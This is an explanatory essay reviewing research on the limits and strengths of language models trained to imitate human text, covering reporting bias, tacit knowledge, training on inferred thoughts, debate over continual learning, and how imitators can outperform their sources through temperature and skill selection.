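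Models trained on LAION scored 26% to 31% on questions about the positions of objects, where guessing would get 25%. More captions and larger models didn't help. Commercial models did much better. OpenAI's o1 scored 98% on positions and 97% on whether a photo showed the moments before or after an event, but only 65% on what an object was *not*. The developers of the commercial models haven't published their training data, so it's unclear whether scale helped or someone had deliberately collected the missing examples. These models date from 2024, so current ones may have improved.

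People can sometimes supply the missing information if they are asked for it. Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 photos under different instructions. With ordinary instructions, 2 captions mentioned something that wasn't the case and 2 mentioned what came before or after. When the instructions asked for both, those counts rose to 52 and 44. Reporting bias therefore comes largely from habit, not from an inability to put things into words.

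### Tacit knowledge

Asking people how they do something only works if they know the answer. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for what people know but do not or cannot put into words. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in 1966. Most people can recognize a friend's face in a crowd without being able to explain how. Polanyi also worked out a rule that cyclists follow to stay upright. For a given amount of lean, the sharpness of their turn is inversely proportional to the square of their speed. Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it doesn't teach anyone to ride.

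Scientists also depend on tacit knowledge. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser. He found nobody who had succeeded using written sources alone. The successful builders had all been in contact with people who already had a working laser. Among other things, the written sources left out that certain wires had to be short, and some builders had kept them short without realizing that it mattered. This kind of tacit knowledge is easy to write down once somebody notices it, but putting a cyclist's sense of balance into words may never be of much use.

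### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers were comparatively easy to make perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection has had far longer to improve perception and movement than abstract reasoning, so seeing and walking feel effortless to people while reasoning feels hard.

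If Moravec was right, the skills that required the most evolutionary search are also the ones people are least able to write down. Pretraining on text would then be a much better shortcut to algebra than to folding laundry.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared the amount of data in text and in vision in 2024:

- **Text for a large language model:** 10^13 tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10^13 bytes
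- **What a four-year-old has seen:** 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million optic nerve fibers × 10 bytes per second ≈ 10^15 bytes

By this estimate, the child has received about 50 times as much data as the model. The result depends heavily on the assumptions. In later talks, LeCun assumed 1 byte per second for each fiber and a larger text collection, and the two totals came out about equal.

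The usual objection is that raw bytes aren't the same as useful information. Most of what the eye sends to the brain is very similar to what it sent a moment earlier, whereas people choose words to tell readers something new. LeCun replies that a learner needs redundancy, because completely unpredictable data has no patterns to find. That is a good reason not to dismiss visual data, but the number of bytes still doesn't measure how much there is to learn. People who are blind from birth receive none of these bytes and still learn to speak and reason, so most of the visual data can't be necessary for abstract thought, although it may be very important for learning to drive.

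### Text as the product of hidden thoughts

No amount of inference from text is likely to recover a cyclist's sense of balance, but the reasoning behind a passage may be easier to reconstruct. One approach treats each passage x as the product of a thought z that the writer didn't record. The probability of the passage is then

p(x) = Σ p(z) × p(x | z)

where the sum runs over all possible thoughts, p(z) is the probability of a thought, and p(x | z) is the probability of the passage given that thought.

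Suppose Tom forgets to carry the one 70% of the time. When he forgets, he writes 75 for 47 + 38 in 90% of cases, and when he remembers, he writes it in only 1%. The probability of 75 is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.633. Forgetting accounts for 0.63 of that, so someone who sees the answer 75 can be more than 99% sure that Tom forgot.

For real text, there are far too many possible thoughts to add up. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, instead have a language model read the passage and propose a few. If q(z | x) is the probability that the model proposes a particular thought after reading the passage, the thought's score is

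w = p(z) × p(x | z) / q(z | x)

A thought scores well if it was plausible before the passage appeared and makes the passage likely. Dividing by q corrects for thoughts that the model proposes too often. A "thought" that copied the passage would make the passage certain, but would be just as hard to predict in advance as the passage itself. The average score over many proposals equals p(x), so better guesses about the thoughts also give a better estimate of how likely the text was.

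This calculation scores a thought by how much it helps to predict the text. It doesn't use the writer's real thoughts, so a thought can score well even if nobody ever had it.

### Training on inferred thoughts

*Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024), an early system of this kind, used a simpler score. A model with 7 billion parameters wrote a short thought after every token of ordinary web text, then predicted the next few tokens. RL made a thought more likely if it improved the prediction more than other thoughts at the same point. Without any training on the test questions, the model improved from 5.9% to 10.9% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and from 36.3% to 47.2% on a test of common sense. The thoughts helped most with tokens that were hard to predict.

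Ruan and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, supply the thoughts. They started with a small language model of 1.1 billion parameters and 480 million tokens of mathematical web pages. GPT-4o-mini inserted missing background and reasoning steps between the sentences, writing about 2.3 tokens for each original one. The small model then trained on 8 billion tokens in total, repeating text where necessary. MATH, the harder of the two tests here, consists of competition problems:

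| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original text, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 8 billion tokens of different text, no repeats | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Paraphrases by GPT-4o-mini | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| Paraphrases with reasoning steps | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Original text with inferred thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

With the added thoughts, the original text was more useful than 17 times as much fresh text. Rewording alone helped much less, so the reasoning was important. But GPT-4o-mini was also far better at mathematics than the small model, and its thoughts could add knowledge that wasn't in the web pages, so some of the gain is ordinary distillation.

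To reduce this dependence, Ruan and colleagues trained the small model on a limited set of thoughts from GPT-4o-mini, then had it write its own. The model wrote four thoughts for each piece of text, and the program picked one at random, with higher-scoring thoughts more likely to be picked. A new copy of the model then trained on the results and wrote the thoughts for the next round. Accuracy on MATH improved for three rounds with the same original text and no further help from GPT-4o-mini.

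Two other methods use RL to reward thoughts that improve next-token prediction. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the model received a reward only if its prediction was correct after it had reasoned about the text. Accuracy on the hardest tokens rose from 20.4% to 23.8%. But the model had already learned to reason before this training, and the text consisted of just 4,428 competition problems with their solutions. The tests used other problems from the same collection, so they show little about how the method would work on ordinary web pages.

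Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, used a reward that also recognizes partial improvements:

reward = log p(next token | text so far, thought) − log p(next token | text so far)

A model with 1.7 billion parameters improved from 30.3% to 36.0% on average across math and science tests, while ordinary training on the same text raised it only to 30.9%. The advantage remained when the ordinary method received 35 times as much data to equalize computation. But after both versions went through the same further training in reasoning, the gap between them shrank from 5.2 percentage points to 2.6, evidently because the later training taught some of the same skills.

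The best estimate so far of how much real text such thoughts can replace comes from Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*. They trained small models on 200 million tokens of web text, plus material that a larger model had written about each document:

- **Rephrased copies** were worth as much as having 1.48 times the real text.
- **Rephrased copies joined into one long document** were worth 1.64 times.
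- **Thoughts inserted into the original document** were worth 1.80 times.

About half of the advantage of thoughts over separate rephrased copies may therefore come from keeping related material together. The larger model had also learned from far more text than the small ones, so distillation may explain some of the gain, although Kim and colleagues argue that it doesn't explain all of it. Even if distillation explained none of the gain, a factor of 1.8 would be tiny compared with the 150,000-fold difference between Llama 3's training text and the language a 10-year-old has encountered.

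Thoughts can't help with every token that is hard to predict. If a sentence introduces a stranger's phone number, reasoning about the earlier text won't reveal it. Que, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *REER-PT*, therefore add thoughts only before sentences that are hard to predict but follow from their context. They keep a thought only if it makes the following text easier to predict without giving the sentence away. This turned 23 billion tokens into 42 billion. A model with 680 million parameters gained at most 2.07 percentage points on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

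These experiments are small by the standards of commercial models. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) reports that added thoughts improved both data efficiency and final performance with up to 100 billion training tokens, less than 0.3% of what Alibaba used for Qwen3. Developers of leading models also teach reasoning after pretraining, by rewarding correct answers. Gains from inferred thoughts would have to persist after that training to justify the extra computation.

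### Recording people while they think

Researchers can record thoughts as they occur instead of inferring them from finished text. Psychologists have long asked people to think aloud while solving problems. Mark Fox, K. Anders Ericsson and Ryan Best combined 94 studies in 2011 and found that thinking aloud had almost no effect on how well people did, although it slowed them down. Such recordings include wrong turns that a written solution would omit, but they are scarce compared with ordinary text and miss whatever people can't put into words.

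In 2023, Shengran Hu and Jeff Clune tested the value of training on thoughts as well as actions, with a method they named Thought Cloning. Their system learned to predict a demonstrator's thought, and then to predict the action from the thought and the situation. In a simulated world of rooms, doors and keys, it learned faster than ordinary behavior cloning and coped better with unfamiliar tasks. However, a program generated the thoughts from an automatic solver's plan, so each one correctly explained the next few actions. People's accounts of their own reasons are often less reliable.

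Eye movements and brain activity may reveal things that people can't report. *WBE and DRL* (2018), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, proposes a middle course between learning everything from scratch and copying a particular brain neuron by neuron. A network would learn a task while also learning to match recordings of many people doing it. For example, a driver's gaze shows which parts of the road matter, so the network wouldn't have to learn this from the task alone. Gwern was surprised that such methods worked at all, and suspected that using more ordinary data would usually work better.

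*Large Language Models Suggest a Path to Ems* compares training on brain activity to a form of distillation in which the student learns from the teacher's internal activity as well as its outputs. The post suggests collecting the data with brain implants, but it doesn't test the idea. So far, the evidence is stronger for training on eye movements than on brain activity.

In 2019, Ruohan Zhang and colleagues published 117 hours of recordings of people playing 20 Atari games, including where the players were looking. Adding a model of human gaze to an imitator raised its game performance by 115%. The gaze data may have helped by reducing causal confusion, in which an imitator bases its actions on things that merely coincided with the player's actions rather than on what caused them.

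Brain recordings have helped less. In 2019, Dan Schwartz, Mariya Toneva and Leila Wehbe trained BERT to predict the brain activity of people reading. It got better at this, even for people whose recordings it hadn't seen, but its performance on language tasks stayed much the same. In 2024, Omer Moussa, Dietrich Klakow and Toneva had more success with speech models, which improved at tasks involving meaning after training on brain scans of people listening to stories. Most such scans are coarse. A scanner typically takes a picture every second or two, and each point in the picture combines the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons.

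Videos are the most plentiful recordings of bodily skills. In 2024, Simar Kareer and colleagues had people wear camera glasses while doing tasks such as folding clothes, and trained a robot on this footage together with recordings of the robot itself. An extra hour of human footage improved the robot's performance more than an extra hour of robot data, partly because people can demonstrate a task many more times in an hour by hand than by operating a robot. But a camera doesn't record how hard someone grips a cup, and a robot's hand doesn't work like a human one, so the team still needed some recordings from the robot.

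### Can enough text reveal the process behind it?

Ilya Sutskever argued in 2023 that predicting the next token well enough means understanding the reality that produced it. If so, a sufficiently good model would recover the missing thoughts without any special method. Zelikman and colleagues accept a version of this, noting that in principle generated thoughts would not help a model that already predicted text perfectly.

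More text narrows down the possible explanations for what someone wrote. If Tom gets one sum wrong, he may have forgotten to carry, or he may have copied a classmate. A hundred of his sums will make it fairly clear whether he goes wrong mainly when he has to carry. If he does, representing this habit will help a model predict all hundred answers.

Different thoughts can produce the same text. To double 47, one person doubles 50 and subtracts 6, while another adds 80 and 14. Both write 94, so correct answers alone can't show who used which method. If x is the text and z is the thinking behind it, many combinations of p(z) and p(x | z) give the same p(x). Even perfect prediction of the text therefore can't identify the thoughts, unless people also make different mistakes or write about their methods.

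A model may also learn an easier way to predict text than following the writer's reasoning. Dong and colleagues print an example in which a model has to continue the phrase "we can go over some" in a lesson on calculating the length of a vector. The model's reasoning lists "examples", "steps" and "methods" because these words are common in teaching materials. This is a sensible way to guess the word, but it involves no reasoning about vectors. Centaur's predictions of people's choices had a similar weakness.

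In mathematics or programming, a model may not need to recover the original thoughts. A model that finds its own proof doesn't need a record of the mathematician's failed attempts, and it can try other approaches, including ones that fail, if something checks the result. Inferred thoughts can be useful for the same reason, even if no person ever had them.

Bodily skills are different. A match report will mention that a tennis player won the last point with a backhand, but its wording would be the same whatever signals the player's brain sent to each muscle. Even a perfect predictor of match reports would therefore not need to work out those signals.

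## Whether imitation can reproduce the human ability to keep learning

A tennis player's brain changes with practice, so a system that perfectly imitates the player today won't necessarily improve as the player does over the next ten years. Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience while a system is in use, not only during a separate training stage. In March 2026, Steven Byrnes argued that a language model can't acquire this ability by imitating people who have it.

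### Byrnes's argument

A model's weights, or parameters, normally stay fixed once developers release it. Its context window is the limited amount of text it can take into account at once, including what it has written so far. To choose the next token, the model runs a forward pass, a single calculation that takes this text through a fixed series of layers. Unlike the weights, the intermediate results of this calculation, called activations, change with every new text.

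Byrnes's main example is a deep Q-network, an RL system from 2013 that learned to play Atari games. It begins with random moves and changes its weights as it plays. Suppose a transformer watches one learn the game *Breakout* and is trained to predict its moves. Its developers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play on. Byrnes expects it to stop improving, for these reasons:

1. The deep Q-network would get better because further play keeps changing its weights.
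2. The transformer can't change its own weights. To keep up, it would have to work out in its activations what millions of weight updates would do to a different network.
3. An ideal imitator with unlimited computation could consider every possible program, identify the network's learning algorithm and run it. A real transformer is limited to what its forward passes can compute.
4. In practice, the only way to find out what millions of updates do is to carry them out. A system that does this is running a learning algorithm, not imitating one.

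Byrnes thinks the same is true of people. A model might imitate Joe as he is today, and Joe after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics. But it couldn't imitate the process that changed him, at least not well enough to continue for years into a field nobody has written about.

Byrnes thinks better record-keeping wouldn't solve this problem, because knowledge is more than stored information. No set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert. He did not conclude that language models are unintelligent or can't lead to superintelligence.

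### A model that has never seen linear algebra

Byrnes illustrates the difference with a thought experiment. Developers remove linear algebra and everything that depends on it from a language model's training data, train the model from scratch, and then put linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that the books don't answer and develop the subject further.

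His reason is serial depth, the number of steps a system can carry out one after another. A reader has to know what a matrix is before learning to multiply matrices, and understand multiplication before learning about eigenvectors (directions that a matrix stretches or shrinks without turning). A transformer processes all the words of a textbook in parallel, but each layer can use only what earlier layers have worked out. In a 100-layer transformer, the longest chain of dependent steps is therefore 100 layers, however long the textbook is. A student's brain changes as she reads, so a sentence that meant nothing to her in the first week may be easy by the fourth.

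Nobody had run this experiment when Byrnes described it, although models trained only on old text would allow something similar. His indirect evidence was that developers spend billions of dollars a year on training data, that people doing very original work find that models fall back on familiar concepts, and that models struggle with unusual private codebases. These observations may have other explanations. Good training data would be valuable even if models learned well from their context, and a model may fail in a large codebase because it didn't find the right file. Byrnes also cited mathematicians' impression that AI had not produced useful new concepts, but AI systems went on to prove several famous conjectures later in 2026.

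### Written reasoning and stored activations

In the discussion that followed, one commenter replied that a model can reason in writing. Each token it writes goes back into the first layer, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning in a 100-layer model allow up to a million layers of sequential computation. The model could work out what a matrix is, write an explanation suited to itself, and process that explanation in its early layers, leaving later layers free to work out eigenvectors.

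Byrnes answered that such an explanation would be just another textbook. The existing textbooks already explain matrices, and a model that can't understand them in one forward pass will have the same trouble with its own notes. Even if a student could send her finished notes back in time to herself, she would still need weeks to learn the subject.

The commenter also pointed out that a model stores some of its activations for earlier tokens in a key-value cache and uses them when processing later ones. A stored representation of "matrix" could therefore have much the same effect as a changed weight. The cache has plenty of room for such representations. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, it takes up about 0.33 megabytes per token, or 42 gigabytes (about 30% of the size of the weights) for a full context window of 128,000 tokens.

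But the cache doesn't remove the limit on depth. A result that took 60 layers to work out is available to later tokens only from layer 61 onward. To make it available to the early layers, the model has to write it out as tokens, each of which carries no more than about 16 bits.

Both sides accept this description of the architecture but disagree about whether a model could write explanations good enough to make a difficult concept usable within one forward pass. That is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on the model. Written conclusions can save steps, since a reader can use a theorem without repeating its proof. It's less clear how well this works when the theorem, the terms in it and the terms used to define those are all new.

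The commenter agreed that current models are bad at this, and that pretraining might not teach it, but thought RL could. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* makes a similar case and sketches how. After a task, the model writes short memories and longer documentation. Fresh copies then attempt other tasks with these notes, and the reward depends on how well they do, with a penalty for long memories. Including some unrelated tasks would teach the model when to ignore its notes.

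The essay did not test this scheme, but it estimates that the notes would fit for 50 days if half of a million-token context window were free for memories and the model wrote 1,000 tokens about each of ten tasks a day. By then developers might have released a better model, which could take over the notes and condense them. The essay acknowledges that the real gains in intelligence would come from the new model, not the notes. Byrnes doubts that even RL can teach a model with fixed weights to learn as people do, because the model would still have to fit all later learning into its activations.

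### How much learning fits in the activations

Karpathy's example of in-context learning, fitting a line to pairs of numbers, requires no change to the weights. In 2022, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed how a simplified attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens, can carry out a step of gradient descent. Suppose the context contains N pairs of numbers (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the task is to find a slope w so that y = wx. Starting from w = 0, one step with learning rate η gives

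w = (η/N) × Σ xᵢyᵢ

For a new number x, the prediction is therefore

wx = (η/N) × Σ yᵢ(xᵢx)

An attention layer can compute this sum by multiplying the new x by each earlier xᵢ and using the products to weight the yᵢ. With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a learning rate of 0.4, the slope is 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, so the prediction for x = 3 is 6.

In this construction, each additional step requires another layer. A 100-layer network could therefore perform about 100 steps in a forward pass, while Byrnes's argument concerns millions of steps. He accepts that activations might reproduce what a person learns in a minute, but not what a community of scientists learns in a century.

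Michael Laskin and colleagues reported in 2022 that a model could learn a longer learning process by imitation. They trained a transformer on records of RL systems gradually improving, a method they called algorithm distillation. Byrnes suspects that the transformer learned how to do the tasks rather than how to learn. Similarly, someone who beats a video game opponent in two tries after watching a friend take 20 has mostly learned how to beat that opponent.

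He proposes a test that could settle the matter. Researchers would end the records before the teacher reaches its best performance, then check whether the imitator keeps improving beyond anything it has seen. One commenter reported a small, related success, in which a network trained to imitate a rule for choosing among slot machines over 50 turns kept learning until turn 100. But following that rule only requires tracking how often each machine has been tried and its average payout, which is far simpler than updating the weights of a neural network.

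### Agents that keep their notes

Automating AI research might not require anything as difficult as inventing linear algebra. The commenter who defended written reasoning argued that statistics, machine learning and related fields already have well-developed concepts, and that many improvements need few new ones. Byrnes similarly argues that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do many eight-hour programming tasks by recombining what they already knew.

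Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, measured how much agents benefit from experience in such work. Five agents based on leading models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, worked through series of related machine-learning problems, with 30 minutes for each problem. In one condition, an agent kept its conversation, files and results from earlier problems, while in the other it started each problem afresh.

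A quarter of the way through the time limit, the agents with experience led by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the end, the lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents still did better with experience. Part of the early lead came from reaching a working solution sooner, by as much as 9 minutes, because an agent scored zero until it had one. For most agents and problems, the researchers ran each condition only once. The results suggest that stored experience saves time on familiar kinds of research, but they don't show that it makes an agent a better researcher.

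*AhaBench* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness when models had to extract a lesson for themselves. Five models tried to solve mysteries by asking up to 20 questions, either with no preparation or after seeing the solutions to six other mysteries. Only Qwen 3.6 Plus clearly benefited from the solutions, improving by 12.6 points out of 100.

The models learned much more from explicit instruction. In another test, a model first tried a calculation and then received either the answer alone or the answer with an explanation and code. It then had to do the same kind of calculation with new inputs:

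| Model | Answer only | Answer, explanation and code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 32% | 64% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 6% | 94% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Thinking | 0% | 90% |

An answer contains much less information than a worked method, so people would presumably show a gap too. The high scores in the last column are evidence that fixed weights don't prevent a model from using a procedure it has just been taught. But the explanations used ordinary mathematics and programming, which the models already knew. A model that didn't know linear algebra would also have to learn the concepts in the explanation, which is harder.

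Agents also struggle with longer sequences of work. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gave them 120 series of five professional assignments, with later assignments building on earlier ones. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, completed 47.7% of the assignments. This score reflects the agent's existing ability to do each job as well as what it learned along the way, and a failure ended the series.

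### Methods that change the weights

The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) counts both notes and weight updates as continual learning if they affect later behavior. Byrnes's narrower definition requires an algorithm that keeps changing the weights. The main difficulty with updating weights is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new overwrites what a network had already learned.

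A common way to limit the damage is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a news article from early 2026, compares this to putting sticky notes in a cookbook. The notes work for small changes, but turning the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual would take a lot of them.

Doc-to-LoRA, which the company Sakana AI released in February 2026, produces these extra weights without a separate training run for each document. A second network, trained on many examples, reads the document and generates the weights directly. Someone in the discussion offered this as evidence against Byrnes, who replied that it wasn't the kind of learning he meant. The method overcomes one practical obstacle by moving information from the context into the weights almost instantly, but this doesn't settle whether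 repeated updates could build up a new field of knowledge.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on the same small model, Qwen3-8B. The tests included a series of unrelated tasks, facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, and predictions of stock prices from company reports. No type of method did well on all of them:

| Method | What it did well | Where it failed |
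|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the model's instructions | Learned new tasks and facts quickly | Lost much of the gain when the task changed |
| Distillation from the model's own earlier version | Added skills while keeping old ones | Damaged knowledge of facts that had not changed |
| RL with rewards for correct answers | Updated facts with little damage to others | Got worse when rewards were noisy |
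| Compressing the context | Left existing knowledge mostly intact | Learned little that was new |

Larger models may behave differently, but given these results, one simple fix for forgetting is unlikely to be enough. A system also has to recognize which parts of its knowledge are out of date.

In November 2026, Fan, He and colleagues, in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, had a model with 27 billion parameters edit its own weights without gradient descent. They gave the model its weights, graded answers and the ability to run itself, and it used these to diagnose its errors and change the weights responsible. One edit raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems it had not seen. The model also repaired a deliberately damaged copy of itself, raising the copy's accuracy on image tests from 7% to 70%, although it had diagnosed the damage using only math problems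 in text. These improvements last, unlike those from a longer prompt. But Byrnes's view is easier to reconcile with a model correcting faults in a trained network than with one learning a subject that was missing from its training data.

### Imitation alone and systems built on imitation

The evidence considerably supports Byrnes's argument as a claim about imitation alone. Learning to predict what people write doesn't give a network a way to make lasting changes to itself once its weights are frozen, and what it can learn in context so far falls well short of what people learn over years. The serial-depth argument makes this limit plausible, but doesn't prove that written reasoning could never overcome it.

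A system built on imitation may still be able to keep learning. The training objective doesn't prevent this, because a model can go on predicting text while its weights change. NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory* describes a method called TTT-E2E that does this, using the text in the context window as further training data. Byrnes himself says that a system that repeatedly trained on its own output would count as a continual learner. He doubts that a closed group of language models could invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights this way, but that is a separate prediction, which experiments could prove wrong.

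Imitation might also help a system get around the limit in step 2 of his argument. Human text doesn't record the updates in a writer's brain, but it includes textbooks on machine learning and the code for many learning algorithms. A model that has learned from these can write and run a training program instead of simulating millions of weight updates in its activations.

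## How a pure imitator can outperform the people it copies

During training, a model that learns only by predicting text may become better at some things than anyone who wrote the text. This can happen without any reward for correct answers, even though the training objective favors reproducing people's mistakes. The model may stop improving once its developers freeze its weights.

### Why the loss is lowest at the human distribution

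Suppose a large class has to add 47 and 38. Of the pupils, 70% write 85, and the other 30% forget to carry the one and write 75. If a model gives 85 a probability of q and gives 75 the rest, its average loss on their answers is

−0.7 log₂ q − 0.3 log₂(1 − q)

The average loss is lowest at q = 0.7, where it is 0.88 bits. A model that gave 85 a probability of 99% would be better at arithmetic, but its average loss would be 2.0 bits, because its loss on each 75 would be 6.6 bits.

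The same is true of any text. If p is the distribution of what people write in some context and q is the model's distribution,

average loss = H(p) + Σ p log₂(p / q)

The entropy, H(p), measures how unpredictable people are in that context, and no model can reduce it. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between the model and people. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

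Base models get close to this minimum in short conversations. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) had base models with up to 24 billion parameters write the next turn in conversations from Reddit and from two collections of chats with AI assistants. They compared these turns with the ones people had written, using MAUVE, a score that is close to 1 when two sets of texts are statistically indistinguishable. The base models scored 0.95 to 0.97, and versions trained as assistants scored substantially lower. The base models also assigned human replies about the same probability per token as their own, as expected if both come from the same distribution.

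MAUVE compares collections of text, so a high score doesn't mean a model predicts each individual well. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that an exact match would take a prohibitive amount of data, so even well-trained base models make errors of their own. But Kang and colleagues say that base models reproduce many typical human errors but usually make them less often than people do.

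A model that matched the class's distribution of answers exactly and picked from it at random would be right 70% of the time. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that such a model can't beat its best source if all the sources are equally likely to answer every question. Its distribution is the average of theirs, so its expected score is the average of their scores, which can't exceed the highest one. To beat its best source, the model has to favor the most likely answers, or the sources have to write more about what they know best.

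### Averaging out errors

Suppose three advisers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that all three are right is 0.7³ = 0.343, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. A majority vote is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With 11 such advisers, it would be right 92% of the time.

The gain depends on the advisers making different mistakes. If they all get their answers from the same newspaper, they are right or wrong together, and the majority is right only 70% of the time. If they rely on the newspaper for half the questions and answer the rest independently, the majority is right 74.2% of the time.

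Lowering a language model's sampling temperature works something like taking a vote. A temperature of τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales them all to add up to 1. At τ = 1 nothing changes. At τ = 0.5, the probability of 85 in the class example rises from 70% to 84%, and at τ = 0.1 it exceeds 99.9%. The model then almost always gives the most common answer, even though its weights haven't changed.

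Zhang and colleagues proved that a model can outperform even a single source, if that source is usually right and otherwise answers at random. The method fails when the source's usual answer is wrong. If Tom forgets to carry in 70% of his sums, for example, a model imitating him at a low temperature would make the same mistake almost every time.

Researchers tested whether an imitator can outperform the people it copies by training transformers with 50 million parameters on human chess games from the website Lichess. The training data contained only the written moves and results, not the rules or views of the board. Each model trained on games by players up to a certain rating. At a sampling temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. When they sampled from the unchanged distribution, they did not exceed the rating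 limits of their training data.

Most of this improvement came from a small number of positions. For the model limited to 1000, the low temperature raised the chance of winning, as estimated by the chess program Stockfish, by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The model played Stockfish's top-ranked move 30% of the time instead of 23%. A weak player may make reasonable moves for most of a game and then blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, the most common move in a position is often a good one.

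The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass that rating. Zhang and colleagues think its training data was less varied, and the moves in common positions were more alike. They suggest that someone rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that random errors alone don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000 players. However, they compared only three rating limits and could measure variety only in positions that occurred often. They also stress that their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond the reach of a human expert.

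Some of the same researchers later studied how many sources a model needs. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on paragraphs by simulated experts about fictional people and places. With 100 experts who each got only 20% of the facts right, the model got more than 80% right. The experts' errors were scattered over many different names, so the correct name was still the most common. On yes-or-no questions, the majority would usually be wrong, because experts who made an error would all give the same wrong answer.

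Shared errors remove this advantage. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes small models trained on a mix of correct and incorrect solutions. A model favored the correct solution in 74.5% of test pairs when the errors were random, but in 47.2%, about chance, when all the errors followed one wrong rule.

Combining several models can also help, even though they learn from much of the same text. On 94 forecasting questions in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), two trained methods of combining the models' forecasts were more accurate than any single model because the models made different errors. A prediction market, in which people bet on the outcomes, still beat every model by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6.

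### Sharpening whole answers

Because temperature is applied to one token at a time, lowering it can miss the most likely answer. Suppose a model starts an answer with "First" 60% of the time and then continues in one of three equally likely ways. The other 40% of the time, it starts with "Since" and always continues the same way. At a very low temperature, it will choose "First" and give an answer whose original probability was only 20%, even though the answer starting with "Since" had a probability of 40%.

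Power sampling avoids this by raising the probability of each whole answer to a power α greater than 1. There are too many possible answers to do this exactly, so *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) approximates it by repeatedly revising parts of an answer. With no further training and no check on correctness, base models using this method solved reasoning problems about as well as models trained with rewards.

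*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports that sharpening helps only when the base model is already reasonably good at the task, and that choosing among several complete answers often works as well. In *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), sampling with 16 candidates added 12.4 percentage points to a model's score. Training the model to imitate the sharpened distribution added 11.6 points with a single answer per problem. A base model's distribution can evidently contain much better answers than the model usually gives.

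### Combining what different people know

A model sampled at a temperature of 1 can also outperform every writer it copies, if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's. On a test split equally between the fields, each scores 60%. If the lawyer writes 80% of the text about law and the cryptographer writes 80% of the text about cryptography, a model that matches the text is right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of the time. If both write equally about everything, the model also scores 60%.

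Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection. For two experts a and b, they proved that a model trained on both can beat both only if

E[(r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b)] > 0

where r_a and r_b are the experts' expected scores on a question, g_a and g_b are the shares of the text about it that each writes, and E is the average over the test questions. In other words, whoever knows more about a subject should tend to write more about it.

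In the experiment, each simulated expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts, spread over some of 5,000 topics. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, and it was higher when the experts kept more closely to what they knew. Unlike voting, imitation works when people outside a field share a misconception, as long as they write less about the subject than the specialists do.

Real text doesn't necessarily have this property. Amateurs may well write more about dieting than doctors do, and an imitator would then favor the amateurs' mistakes. The wording of a question can help, because the shares g_a and g_b depend on the context. If a question reads like part of a medical journal, the text that follows is more likely to come from a doctor.

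### Putting facts together in new ways

Sometimes nobody who contributed to the training text knows the answer to a question. One person may have written that Ana Ruiz directed a certain film, and another that Ana Ruiz was born in Lima, without either of them knowing where the film's director was born. A model that has learned both facts might combine them to answer the question.

Abreu and colleagues tested this with a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. It learned the individual facts almost perfectly and saw up to 80,000 examples of combined facts, each within one expert's knowledge. The test questions required facts from two different experts:

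| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simple guess from how often names occur together | 20% |
| Standard training with all 80,000 examples | 34% |
| The same, with individual facts worded in several ways | 37% |
| Writing out the intermediate fact before answering | Over 60% |

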